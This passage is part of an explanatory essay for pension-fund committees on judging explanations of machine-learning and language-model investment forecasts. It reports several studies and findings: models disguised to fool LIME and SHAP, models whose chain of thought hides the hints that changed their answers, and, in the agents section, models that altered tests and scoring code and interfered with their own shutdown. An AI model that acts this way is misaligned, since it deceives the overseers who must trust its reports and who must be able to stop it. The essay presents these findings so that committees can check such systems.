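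*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions, in 93,510 pairings across 24 datasets, and finds that their explanations differ when the models are of different types. It argues that more data or better tuning would not remove the difference. Another model could therefore make the same forecast as the network from different inputs, so an explanation of the network's forecast is not evidence about what drives share prices.

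### Baselines and correlated inputs

SHAP measures contributions from a baseline, and changing the baseline can change their signs. The company with a cheapness score of 2 gets 2.0 points for cheapness when staff compare it with the average company. If it is a bank and the average bank scores 2.5, comparing it with other banks changes that contribution to 1.0 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.5, although the forecast is still 1.5%.

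*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, or baseline, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this is a fault only if the analyst hides the choice or presents one baseline as the only correct option, because different questions need different baselines. A committee that would sell one share to buy another should probably use the first as its baseline.

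Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. Suppose a model's forecast equals a company's cheapness relative to earnings and ignores its cheapness relative to book value. The two scores have a correlation of 0.95, and the company scores 2 on both. Staff can calculate SHAP in two ways:

- They can replace a missing score with scores from all companies. Earnings then gets 2 points and book value gets 0, which matches the formula. But this can mean running a model on companies that hardly exist, such as one that is very cheap relative to earnings and very expensive relative to book value. A neural network's forecasts for such companies may be erratic.
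- They can average only over companies that resemble this one on the scores they keep. A book value score of 2 implies an earnings score of about 1.9, so book value gets (1.9 + 0)/2 = 0.95 points and earnings gets (2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05. Nearly half of the credit goes to an input that the model never uses.

The two calculations are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent, and *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) notes that inputs are correlated in most realistic datasets. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gave one of two highly correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative one. The study dropped the lower-ranked input of each such pair unless it was among the ten most important, because dropping a top-ten input often made the model worse.

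### Models that hide what they use

All of these problems can arise even when everyone is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can also control what the explanation shows. They built models whose predictions depended only on race or gender, then disguised them so that the explanations would attribute those predictions to harmless inputs. They tested the models on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants.

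When one harmless input was used as a decoy, LIME ranked it most important for every test case in two datasets and for 91% of cases in the third. SHAP did so for 84% to 100% of cases. Two decoys were less effective against SHAP, but race was still not ranked first in about 70% of cases. On real data, the models designed to mislead LIME made exactly the same predictions as the originals, and those designed to mislead SHAP matched them 75% to 91% of the time.

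An investment vendor could have a commercial reason to do something similar, for instance if it charges high fees for a model that mostly follows price momentum. LIME and SHAP rely on the model's responses to artificial cases, which can differ from its responses to real ones. A more direct check is to compare the vendor's actual past forecasts with a simple momentum score. If the two nearly always rank companies in the same order, the fund is paying for momentum, even if the explanation lists other factors.

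### What work since 2025 has repaired

Researchers have proposed repairs for several of these failures. Létoffé and colleagues calculate "corrected SHAP scores" from the sets of inputs that are enough to guarantee the prediction, so an input that cannot affect it gets no credit. For a forecast of returns, staff would also have to decide how large a change in the forecast counts, since almost any change in the inputs moves it a little. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) finds that correlated or irrelevant inputs can distort Shapley scores that measure how much each input improves a model's fit, and corrects this with a nonlinear transformation. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the manipulation that Slack and colleagues demonstrated.

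*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to interactions and correlations between inputs, and searches for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. In the earlier decision tree, cheap companies with debt scores below 1.5 would form such a group, because they all get the same forecast. A committee could give more weight to an explanation for a company in such a group.

None of these repairs will make all methods agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method of this kind can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an explanation, which makes disagreements easier to trace but does not resolve them. In October 2026, *XALIGN* still described disagreement as common in practice and reported that users lacked streamlined ways to understand it.

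### From a forecast to a portfolio's return

SHAP explains a model's forecast but not what the fund earns by acting on it. An input can strongly influence the forecast and still reduce the fund's return, because the resulting trades cost money.

Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, measured the difference by simulating daily trading in 346 large US companies from 2006 to 2024. The trades were bets that shares would tend to reverse moves that five market-wide factors did not explain. Two models, an ensemble of decision trees and a neural network, each turned 18 signals into positions. They retrained both models about once a year on the previous five years of data and deducted a trading cost of 0.05% of each trade's value.

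The network had a better Sharpe ratio than the trees before trading costs (1.31 against 1.02) but a worse one after them (0.58 against 0.62). It traded 26.7% of the portfolio on an average day, which cost about 3.4% a year, more than half of its 6.0% gross return.

To attribute these results, Liang and colleagues start with SHAP's estimate of how each signal affects each position. They then calculate how a slightly stronger signal would change trading, returns, volatility and finally the Sharpe ratio. For the average daily return, the step from before to after costs is

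$$\phi_i(\text{net return}) = \phi_i(\text{gross return}) - c \times \phi_i(\text{turnover})$$

where $c$ is the cost per unit traded. Suppose a signal adds 0.8 percentage points a year to the gross return and raises daily turnover by 8% of the portfolio. The extra trading costs 0.08 × 0.05% × 252 days, or about 1.0 point a year, so the signal lowers the net return by 0.2 points.

For the network, 13 of the 18 signals added to the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only 6 did after costs. Two signals based on a share's latest and predicted unexplained returns helped before costs but were the most harmful after them. A committee that saw only their contribution before costs would have wanted to keep them.

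However, the contributions were uncertain. Liang and colleagues tested each signal's contribution in each year and found that only about 10% were statistically significant at the 5% level. For the network after costs, 33 out of 342 were significant, when chance alone would produce about 17. A committee should therefore be sceptical of a report that ranks all 18 signals by what they earned last year.

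Liang and colleagues also used the attributions to adjust the models without retraining them. They strengthened signals that had recently raised the Sharpe ratio after costs and weakened those that had lowered it. Using the previous year's attributions raised the network's net Sharpe ratio from 0.575 to 0.685, and accumulating them over several years raised it to 0.825. For the trees, the best version combined attributions from both models and raised the ratio from 0.618 to 0.756. All eight versions improved on the original model, seven of them significantly, though one of those only at the 10% level.

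Most of the network's gain came from trading less. In its best version, daily turnover fell to 13.0% and the Sharpe ratio before costs also fell, from 1.31 to 1.15. Consistent with this, a signal's effect on turnover was almost the same the following year, but in a typical year only about 56% of signals kept the same sign in their effect on the net Sharpe ratio. Before adopting the method for a model like this network, a committee should ask whether a simple limit on trading would work as well.

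### What a committee can establish

After-the-fact explanations are most useful for showing staff where to look. For the Japanese company with the currency error, SHAP would probably have pointed them to the price-earnings ratio. A committee can also use these methods to test particular statements about a model, but some statements need other evidence.

| Statement in a committee paper | What would support it |
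|---|---|
| "The forecast would fall below 2% if cheapness dropped to 1.2" | One rerun with the new score |
| "Cheapness accounts for 3 points of the forecast" | A SHAP calculation that states its baseline and how it treats correlated inputs |
| "The model does not use momentum" | Forecasts that stay the same when staff vary momentum for many real companies, not just a SHAP score of 0 |
| "This signal makes money for the fund" | Attribution of returns after costs, with a test of whether the result could be luck |
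| "The forecast is reliable" | Out-of-sample results, which no explanation can replace |
| "Cheap shares earn more because investors avoid troubled companies" | Evidence about investors and returns from outside the model |

If a language model turns the results into prose, someone also has to check the prose against the numbers.

For the two-input network, staff could show the committee all four forecasts of 0%, 2%, −1% and 3%. Members would see that the forecast drops to 2% without momentum, which the SHAP scores don't show. A network with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations for this, but staff could sort the inputs into four groups, such as cheapness, momentum, debt and profitability, and report the 16 forecasts that result from including or leaving out each group. Putting closely correlated inputs in the same group would also avoid dividing the credit between them.

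## Reasons written by language models

Staff can ask a language model whether to buy a company's shares and get a recommendation and a three-page memo within a minute, at almost no cost. The model could have written an equally fluent memo for the opposite recommendation, so a committee that asks for reasons will get them whatever the model recommends.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far,

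$$P(w_n \mid w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose the text so far consists of a company's accounts and the words "We recommend that the fund", and the model gives "buy" a probability of 60% and "avoid" 40%. Whichever word the software picks, the model then calculates the rest of the memo from a text that includes it. After "buy", the likely continuations are reasons for buying. After "avoid", they are reasons for avoiding the same shares. The reasons may happen to match whatever made "buy" more probable, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they do.

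Asking for the reasons first only partly solves the problem. Many recent models write out long working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer then depends on the working, but also directly on the prompt. A remark in the prompt such as "the chief investment officer likes this one" can therefore change the recommendation without appearing in the working.

### Hints that go unmentioned

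To test whether a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) includes what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

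It did so in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and the middle column of the table gives a rough investment equivalent of each type.

| Hint in the test | Investment equivalent | Switches where the working acknowledged it |
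|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | The prompt includes last quarter's memo, which recommended buying | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | The prompt mentions that the chief investment officer favours the deal | 53.9% |
| Hidden data tags contain this answer | A field in the data file marks the deal as approved | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | The prompt explains how staff score the model's memos | 77.7% |
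| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | The prompt includes a leaked document | 79.4% |

Staff are most likely to supply the first two kinds by accident, and those were the ones that the models acknowledged least.

The committee would also normally see only the finished memo, not the working. In a cruder keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same experiment, found that the chain of thought and the final answer diverged in 55.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 94.7% for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash. Answers to exam questions are often short, which may explain part of the gap. A fund should still keep the working, because it may be the only place where the influence appears.

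These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. A second method of judging the same 10,276 switches gave an overall rate of 82.6%. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, whose design Young adapted, reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Most hints did not change the answer. In about one in ten of all runs with a written hint, the model switched its answer without acknowledging the hint in its working. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for investment memos, which have no answer key and may reflect many influences that nobody planted.

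*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, the chief investment officer's enthusiasm might lead a model to concentrate on a company's growth, and the growth might then decide the recommendation. A memo that cited growth would accurately report what decided the recommendation, but a committee would still want to know about the officer's influence, because a sceptical remark might have led the same model to concentrate on debt. The supporting experiments used only three fairly small models.

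### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

Another kind of test changes a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. In early experiments on Claude models, which Young summarises, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If inserting a mistake into a step does not change the answer, the model probably did not need that step.

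Staff can do the same with a memo. If the model's written reasoning includes "earnings grew 12%", they can change it to "earnings fell 12%" and let the model continue from there to a recommendation. If the model still recommends buying, earnings growth was not necessary for the recommendation. It may still have contributed, since a company that is cheap, profitable and free of debt might be worth buying even after a bad year. Staff should therefore also reverse several reasons together.

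A calculation can avoid the problem. Young describes a method in which the model translates a question into a program, which the computer runs to get the answer. A model could likewise write a valuation as a spreadsheet. Anyone could then see from the spreadsheet how a growth rate of 6% leads to a price of $40, but not why the model chose 6%.

### Leanings that do not appear in the memo

A model may be biased towards some investments before it receives any evidence about them. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo et al., 2025) tested six models on 427 large US companies. For each company, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling, each implying a 5% change in price. Each model then made ten buy-or-sell decisions per company, with the arguments in a different order each time. A model's score for a company was the absolute difference between its numbers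 of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten.

Deciding by coin toss would give an average score of about 0.25. Although the arguments were balanced, GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 depending on the sector, and Llama 4 Scout between 0.75 and 0.96. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a preference for large companies, but the scores show only that some models had strong leanings. A model that always sold large companies would get the same score as one that always bought them.

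A separate test measured direction by setting arguments that a recent price trend would continue against arguments that it would reverse. All six models sided with reversal more often, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Most models switched away from their preferred view less than 60% of the time, even when the opposing arguments implied a 15% price change and the supporting ones only 5%. Lee and colleagues warn that this design suits reasoning models poorly, because such models can simply compare the percentages. Newer models might therefore pass the test and still favor one view when the evidence is harder to compare.

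A language model could write a memo that cites only genuine arguments from the file but omits the leaning that decided between them. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) lists other influences researchers have found, including the order of the options, a bias related to foreign markets and preferences for particular financial products.

### One filing and several neutral readings

The wording of a request can also change how a model interprets the facts. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models passages from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by large US companies. Each model returned two scores between −1 (bearish) and +1 (bullish), one for the evidence alone and one tailored to the user. The instructions said that the evidence score must not depend on the user. But when the prompt cast the model as a short-seller, who profits when a share price falls, Llama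 3.3's evidence score dropped by 0.47 on average. The score of one of Google's Gemma models barely changed.

The role influenced which passages the software retrieved. In the short-seller role, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about a possible write-down and restrictive debt at the chipmaker AMD in early 2021. When given passages selected for a neutral reader, the model in the same role wrote about revenue growing 93%, and the evidence score changed by 0.50. But across the four roles that Asaad and colleagues focused on, 69% of the average shift remained when every role received identical passages, so most of the difference came from how the models interpreted the evidence.

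Asaad and colleagues reduced the short-seller effect by a median of 73% by keeping the model as a neutral analyst and describing the user, instead of the model, as worried about large losses. A pension fund should therefore put its appetite for risk in its description of the user. It should be more careful with small companies, where the remaining effect was two to four times as large as for the largest companies.

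The models' reported confidence stayed at around 0.7 to 0.8 in every role, whether the reading was bullish or bearish, so it did not indicate any of this.

### Forecasts from memory

A language model can also seem to forecast a price when its training data contains both a piece of news and articles about what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares surged after news of a loan. A model trained on reports of both the loan and the surge can "predict" the surge from the loan headline, and its memo might attribute the forecast to Kodak's improved finances.

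A backtest applies a model to past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. It is out of sample only if it starts after the model's training data end. Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data end in January 2025, so a backtest on 2015 to 2024 mostly tests its memory. Asaad and colleagues found that returns over the following year were about 3 percentage points higher for the fifth of filings with the highest evidence scores than for the lowest fifth. But the filings date from 2013 to 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training.

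*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that much of the excess return attributed to language models disappeared when the FINSABER testing framework controlled for hindsight and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that are still listed. Staff can check for hindsight by asking the model, without giving it any news, whether a company's shares closed up or down on particular past dates. If it is right much more often than chance, they should discard the backtest for that period.

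Waiting for new data is safer but slow. Scherer's formula implies that a model with a true information ratio of 0.2 has about a 56% chance of being ahead of its benchmark after six months, compared with 50% for a model with no skill. If the fund switches to a newer model every six months, it will never have a long record for any model.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) concludes that language models can outperform the market with current technology. Simple conversational prompts, however, gave inconsistent excess returns and were barely more accurate than chance. An analyst who types a question into a chatbot is using this weaker method, though the resulting memo may be just as well written.

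### A theory for every signal

Committees often reject a pattern in past returns unless someone can give an economic reason why it should continue. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) showed how easily a language model can supply such reasons. They searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns, built from companies' accounts, and kept the 96 that passed a demanding set of statistical tests (95 in the version published in 2026).

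Language models then wrote three complete academic papers about each signal. Each paper gave the signal an inventive name, offered a different theory of why it predicted returns, and cited earlier research in support. Some of the citations were made up. Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that the process could industrialise "HARKing", or hypothesising after the results are known.

The exercise shows that a convincing theory no longer distinguishes one signal from another. The theories may still be true, since their signals had passed the tests. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed signals will keep working, and analysts could once find a good story for 16 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. Rejecting every signal without a story would have raised the share of working signals from 20% to 50%. If a language model can write a good story for all 100, the filter rejects nothing and the share stays at 20%.

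The choice of theory also affects what a committee should expect. Velikov's website describes a version of the project in which separate papers explain the same signal by the slow spread of information, by companies' production decisions and by investors' consumption. If information spreads slowly, the return should shrink as more investors learn to use the signal. If the signal picks shares that fall when people have to cut their spending, the return may last, but the fund will lose money in recessions, when its sponsor can least afford to contribute more. A committee that received only the first explanation would prepare for a shrinking return and not for losses in a recession.

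Staff could ask the model for several rival theories and a prediction that would distinguish them, such as how the signal performed in past recessions. They should also tell the committee how many signals they searched and whether anyone wrote down the theory before seeing the results. Whether a theory written in advance makes a forecast more reliable is a separate question.

### Checking a memo

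The simplest check is to trace every figure and citation to its source. Someone other than the analyst who requested the memo should open each document, confirm that it exists and supports the claim, and look for important facts that the memo left out. In the AMD example, a checker who confirmed the debt and the possible write-down could still have missed the 93% growth in revenue.

Staff can check whether a recommendation is stable by running the request ten times, with the documents in a different order each time, and reporting how many times the model gave each recommendation. A memo that recommends buying means less if four of the other nine memos recommend selling. Repeating an identical request is less useful, because with some settings the model returns almost the same text every time.

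Ten runs of one model that agree are also not ten independent opinions, because they share the same training. Scherer's gain from pooling ten views depends on the views having unrelated errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) concerns a bias shared by supposedly independent trading signals from language models.

Staff can also alter the inputs, as they would with the neural network. They can reverse the figure that the memo presents as decisive, swap the order of two options, replace "long-term investor" with "short-seller", or remove the company's name. If the recommendation changes when they remove the name, the model was using information from outside the file.

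These checks require a record of what produced the memo. A useful log contains the model version, the full prompt, the retrieved documents and passages, the model's working and any discarded drafts. The log matters more when the model is an agent, which can take actions such as searching databases or placing orders. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) distinguishes knowing what an agent is allowed to do from being able to prove what it did. If a memo states that the agent reviewed a company's loan agreements, the log should show that it opened them.

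### What to ask a manager who uses agents

In his November 2026 column for Institutional Investor, Angelo Calvello imagines pension fund staff who are about to approve a hedge fund. The manager shows them an organisation chart with three AI agents. "Atlas" drafts trade ideas, "Sentinel" checks risk limits, and "Ledger" reconciles positions and writes client reports. The staff do not know how to evaluate the agents. Calvello wants asset owners to find out what such agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works.

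Staff could ask for a list of every agent and its permissions, though an article published by INFORMS (2026), a professional body for operations research, reports that organisations frequently cannot produce one. The fund should also ask whether agents can change the tests used to evaluate their work. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) describes AlphaGPT, an agentic system at Man Group that generates trading ideas, writes the code and backtests them. Calvello cites findings that recent models altered tests and scoring code to inflate their results. A manager with such a system should log every backtest, including the failures, and have someone else rerun the successful ones.

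On the second question, the fund should ask for a named person who reviews the logs and can overrule the agents. The answer "Sentinel watches Atlas" is not enough, because the two agents may make the same mistakes if they run on the same language model.

A kill switch needs a realistic test. Calvello cites more than 100,000 trials in which some leading models interfered with their shutdown mechanism so they could complete their work, at rates of up to 97% in some settings. The pension fund can ask when the manager last stopped an agent in the middle of a trade and what happened to the open orders.

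No committee can read a memo for each of an agent's thousands of trades. CFA Institute's article argues that the system's design must therefore provide the "reasonable basis" that the institute's professional standards require. It suggests that committees regularly review how often an agent operates close to its limits, when people overrode it, and how its behaviour changes with the market.

### More to check than a bare number

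Even an incomplete account of a model's reasoning may be better than none. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model without exactly mirroring its computation. If a committee receives only a forecast of 3%, it can check only the model's record. A memo might contain 20 factual claims to check, and a single false one, such as the Japanese company's price of 0.1 times earnings, could expose a serious problem.

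Checking the claims can make the recommendation look better supported than it is. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. Even if all 20 claims about the company are true, the committee has not learned why the model recommended it or whether the model's recommendations make money.

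Committees should therefore ask for the memo and treat it as a list of claims to verify. They can also ask for a second memo arguing against the purchase, as Mubadala and GIC do with their tools. The model can write either memo on request, so getting one is not evidence that its conclusion is right, but the second may contain facts that the first left out.

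## How much accuracy an inspectable model gives up

A committee that asks for an inspectable model will often hear that it must accept worse forecasts in return. How much worse depends on the task, and staff can measure it:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{best model of any kind}) - P(\text{best inspectable model})$$

Here $P$ is out-of-sample performance, such as R² or a Sharpe ratio after trading costs. Both models must forecast the same thing from the same data over the same test period.

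Complex models fit past data better almost by definition, since a flexible model can copy a simple one and then adapt to whatever is left over, including noise. People sometimes defend opaque models on this basis, but a better fit to past data doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) forecasts monthly share returns with a linear regression on three inputs: company size, book value relative to price, and momentum. Its out-of-sample R² was 0.16%. An ordinary regression on 920 inputs had far more freedom to fit the past, but its out-of-sample R² was −3.46%, much worse than forecasting zero for every share.

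### Why the gap may be negligible

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of borrowers' incomes and debts. She argues that short rule lists and simple regressions are often about as accurate on such data as neural networks and tree ensembles, once the inputs have been carefully prepared.

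Rudin's lending example is a 2018 competition that used data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that inspectable models performed as well as black boxes on these data, and an additive model she had helped to build won a prize.

US courts use COMPAS, a score with a secret formula, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. Data entry mistakes can also make models with many inputs less accurate. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

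Interpreting a model can even improve its forecasts. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. The most accurate models they found were short.

Rudin explains these results by arguing that a limited dataset is rarely enough to identify one best model. Many models may predict about equally well on average while disagreeing about individual cases. She calls them a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model, though finding it can be a hard computing problem. The argument gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields, but Rudin does not present it as proof that one always exists.

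The argument also depends on what counts as "about equally well". A lender may accept a readable model that misclassifies a few more borrowers in every thousand, but a similar tolerance would be far too loose for monthly share returns. If the best model has an R² of 0.4%, forecasting zero for every share gives a squared error only 0.4% larger. A committee that accepted any model with a squared error within 1% of the best would therefore accept a forecast of zero for every share. An inspectable model has to match the best model on the tiny part of returns that anyone can forecast.

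Builders face the same problem of scale when they decide how short a model should be. Rudin describes methods that minimise

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule reduces the misclassification rate by at least one percentage point. That threshold may suit a lender, but a comparable one for monthly returns would reject every rule, including the useful ones.

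Researchers can also exaggerate the gap by comparing a good opaque model with a poor inspectable one. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network. Billa and colleagues' comparison of 16 inspectable methods on 216 datasets gives some guidance on what to use instead. Of those datasets, 137 required a numerical forecast and 79 a choice between two categories. The best methods for numerical forecasts were explainable boosting machines, which build an additive model's curves from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits. No method was consistently best at choosing between two categories.

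A return forecast is a number, so staff who compare a neural network only with plain linear regression may overstate how much accuracy the committee would lose by choosing an inspectable model. The benchmark ranks inspectable methods against one another, so it does not measure this loss. But Billa and colleagues cite work by Kruschel and others that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

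### Ranking thousands of shares

Share returns are a harder test of Rudin's view. Gu and colleagues studied nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. Their inputs were 94 facts about each company, the product of each fact and each of eight economic indicators, and 74 industry labels, for a total of 94 × 9 + 74 = 920. They fitted the models to data from 1957 to 1974, chose settings using data from 1975 to 1986, and tested on data from 1987 to 2016, refitting once a year as more data became available.

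| Model | Could a committee read it? | R², all shares | R², 1,000 largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 3 inputs | Yes | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| Linear regression that drops weak inputs | Sometimes: it usually kept fewer than 5 inputs in the first ten test years, but 20 to 40 after 2000 | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| Additive curves | Partly, depending on how many inputs it kept | 0.19% | 0.14% |
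| Linear regression on condensed inputs | No, each of its 20 to 40 inputs blends many others | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| Ensemble of decision trees (random forest) | No | 0.33% | 0.63% |
| Neural network, three layers | No | 0.40% | 0.70% |

The network's R² was about twice that of the best readable model, both for all shares and for the largest companies. Gu and colleagues also used each model's forecasts to build a portfolio, buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and selling short the tenth with the lowest, with companies weighted by market value. Before trading costs, the network's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, against 0.61 for the three-input regression.

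Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to interactions between inputs. In the network, for example, the tendency of a share to reverse last month's move was strongest among small companies. Additive curves cannot represent this, and did not reliably beat straight lines in the test. But Gu and colleagues did not test an additive model with extra terms for chosen pairs of inputs. Their results therefore measure the gap to older inspectable methods, which may be wider than the gap to the best one available now.

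A modest amount of complexity was also enough. The tree methods usually produced small trees, with fewer than six leaves on average, and networks with four or five layers did no better than the three-layer network.

The network's lead is uncertain even with 30 years of test data. Its test statistic against the three-input regression was 2.13, which passes the usual threshold but not the stricter one of 2.64 that allows for 12 comparisons. Against the regression on condensed inputs, the statistic was only 1.19, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

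### After trading costs and in later years

An opaque model may forecast better and still earn less if its forecasts cause more trading. *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, a 2022 paper listed by the investment firm AQR, argues that portfolios built without regard to trading costs rely too much on "fleeting small-scale characteristics" and earn poor returns after costs. It proposes including those costs when choosing the portfolio. In the simulation by Liang and colleagues, the neural network lost its lead over the tree ensemble once they deducted costs. Both models were opaque, but a network could lose its lead over a linear score in the same way.

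The cost of extra trading could eliminate the network's lead that Gu and colleagues found. At a volatility of 10% a year, the difference between Sharpe ratios of 1.35 and 0.61 is worth 7.4 percentage points of return a year. If trading costs 0.05% of each trade's value, the network would lose that advantage by trading roughly an extra 12 times the portfolio's value every month. At 0.5%, which is more plausible for small companies' shares, an extra 1.2 times would be enough. The lead is therefore more believable for large companies, though a fund would also have to pay to borrow the shares it sells short.

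Evidence from more recent years is less direct. Deep and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Fischer and Krauss in which a neural network achieved a Sharpe ratio of 5.8 before trading costs but did notably worse after 2010. Deep and colleagues' own readable trading rules earned almost nothing from 2015 to 2024. The researchers did not test an opaque model on the same shares, so this result does not show that readable rules perform worse than opaque models.

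AQR reported in 2024 that complex models improved stock selection by 50% to 100% compared with a simple linear approach. This broadly agrees with the findings of Gu and colleagues. However, AQR uses machine learning in its own investing, so it has an interest in the result.

Other researchers have tried to keep the gains while making the model easier to read. *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026) tests a Kolmogorov–Arnold model, a network built from one-variable curves that people can plot. From 1987 to 2016, its portfolio weighted by market value had a Sharpe ratio of 1.50, compared with the 1.35 that Gu and colleagues reported. But the new test left out the smallest companies and used different inputs, and according to the paper, the comparison is not controlled. The model is also only partly inspectable, like the consensus-bottleneck network, so even a controlled comparison would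 show at most that a committee can get some readability with little loss of performance.

A model's lead in accuracy on past data may also shrink when many investors use the same model. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that the more accurate of two models on past data can become the less accurate one. Suppose returns equal a signal plus noise, and one model forecasts the whole signal while a second forecasts a quarter of it. On past data, the first model's only error is the noise, while the second also misses three-quarters of the signal. Now suppose investors trade on whichever model they have adopted, and their trading reduces the return by exactly the amount forecast. If they adopt the first model, their trading removes the whole signal, so the forecast is wrong by that amount. If they adopt the second, three-quarters of the signal remains, and the forecast of one quarter is wrong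 by half the signal.

Past data cannot be used to measure how strong this effect will be if nobody was trading on the model at the time. A simple model that directs a lot of money can suffer from it too, so choosing a readable model does not prevent it. A committee should still discount a vendor's historical lead if many other funds buy the same forecasts.

### The dispute over complexity in market timing

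A model that decides when to own more or fewer shares, rather than which shares to own, has only one market return a month to train on, so the usual advice is to keep it small. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024). According to the abstract on AQR's site, they prove that simple models "severely understate return predictability" compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

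Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, describe and re-examine the method, which works as follows:

1. Take 15 monthly indicators, including interest rates, inflation, dividend yields and the latest market return.
2. Multiply each indicator by a random number, add up the results, and take the sine and cosine of the total. Doing this 6,000 times gives 12,000 new inputs.
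3. Fit a linear regression of the next month's market return on these inputs, using only the latest 12 months and penalising large weights.
4. Hold more of the market when the forecast is higher.

Twelve returns cannot determine 12,000 weights, because countless combinations of weights fit the returns perfectly. The method chooses among them by penalizing large weights. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou found that the timing strategy performed better as they added inputs, and concluded that large models capture real patterns that small ones miss.

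Nagel objected in 2025 that the method, with so short a window, amounts to a simple trend-following rule:

$$\text{forecast} \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_x^2} \sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{12-k}{78} R_{t-k}$$

Here $R_{t-k}$ is the market return $k$ months ago and $\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the 15 indicators over the past year. The latest month gets 15% of the weight and the oldest about 1%, and the rule takes larger positions when the indicators have varied less. If this is all the method does, it has found no hidden relationship such as one between inflation and share prices.

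In a reply the same year, Kelly and Malamud said that Nagel had derived his rule from their results, so nobody had been using it as a benchmark beforehand. They also argued that other rules based on the indicators' volatility describe the model better. They have a point about history, since a rule discovered by studying a model does not prove that the model was useless before the discovery. But a committee choosing today could use Nagel's rule and follow every step.

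Guo and colleagues avoid the hindsight problem by comparing the method with a much older benchmark, the average return over the same 12 months. They also added the constant that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had left out of the regression. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios, using the penalty that worked best in the original study.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
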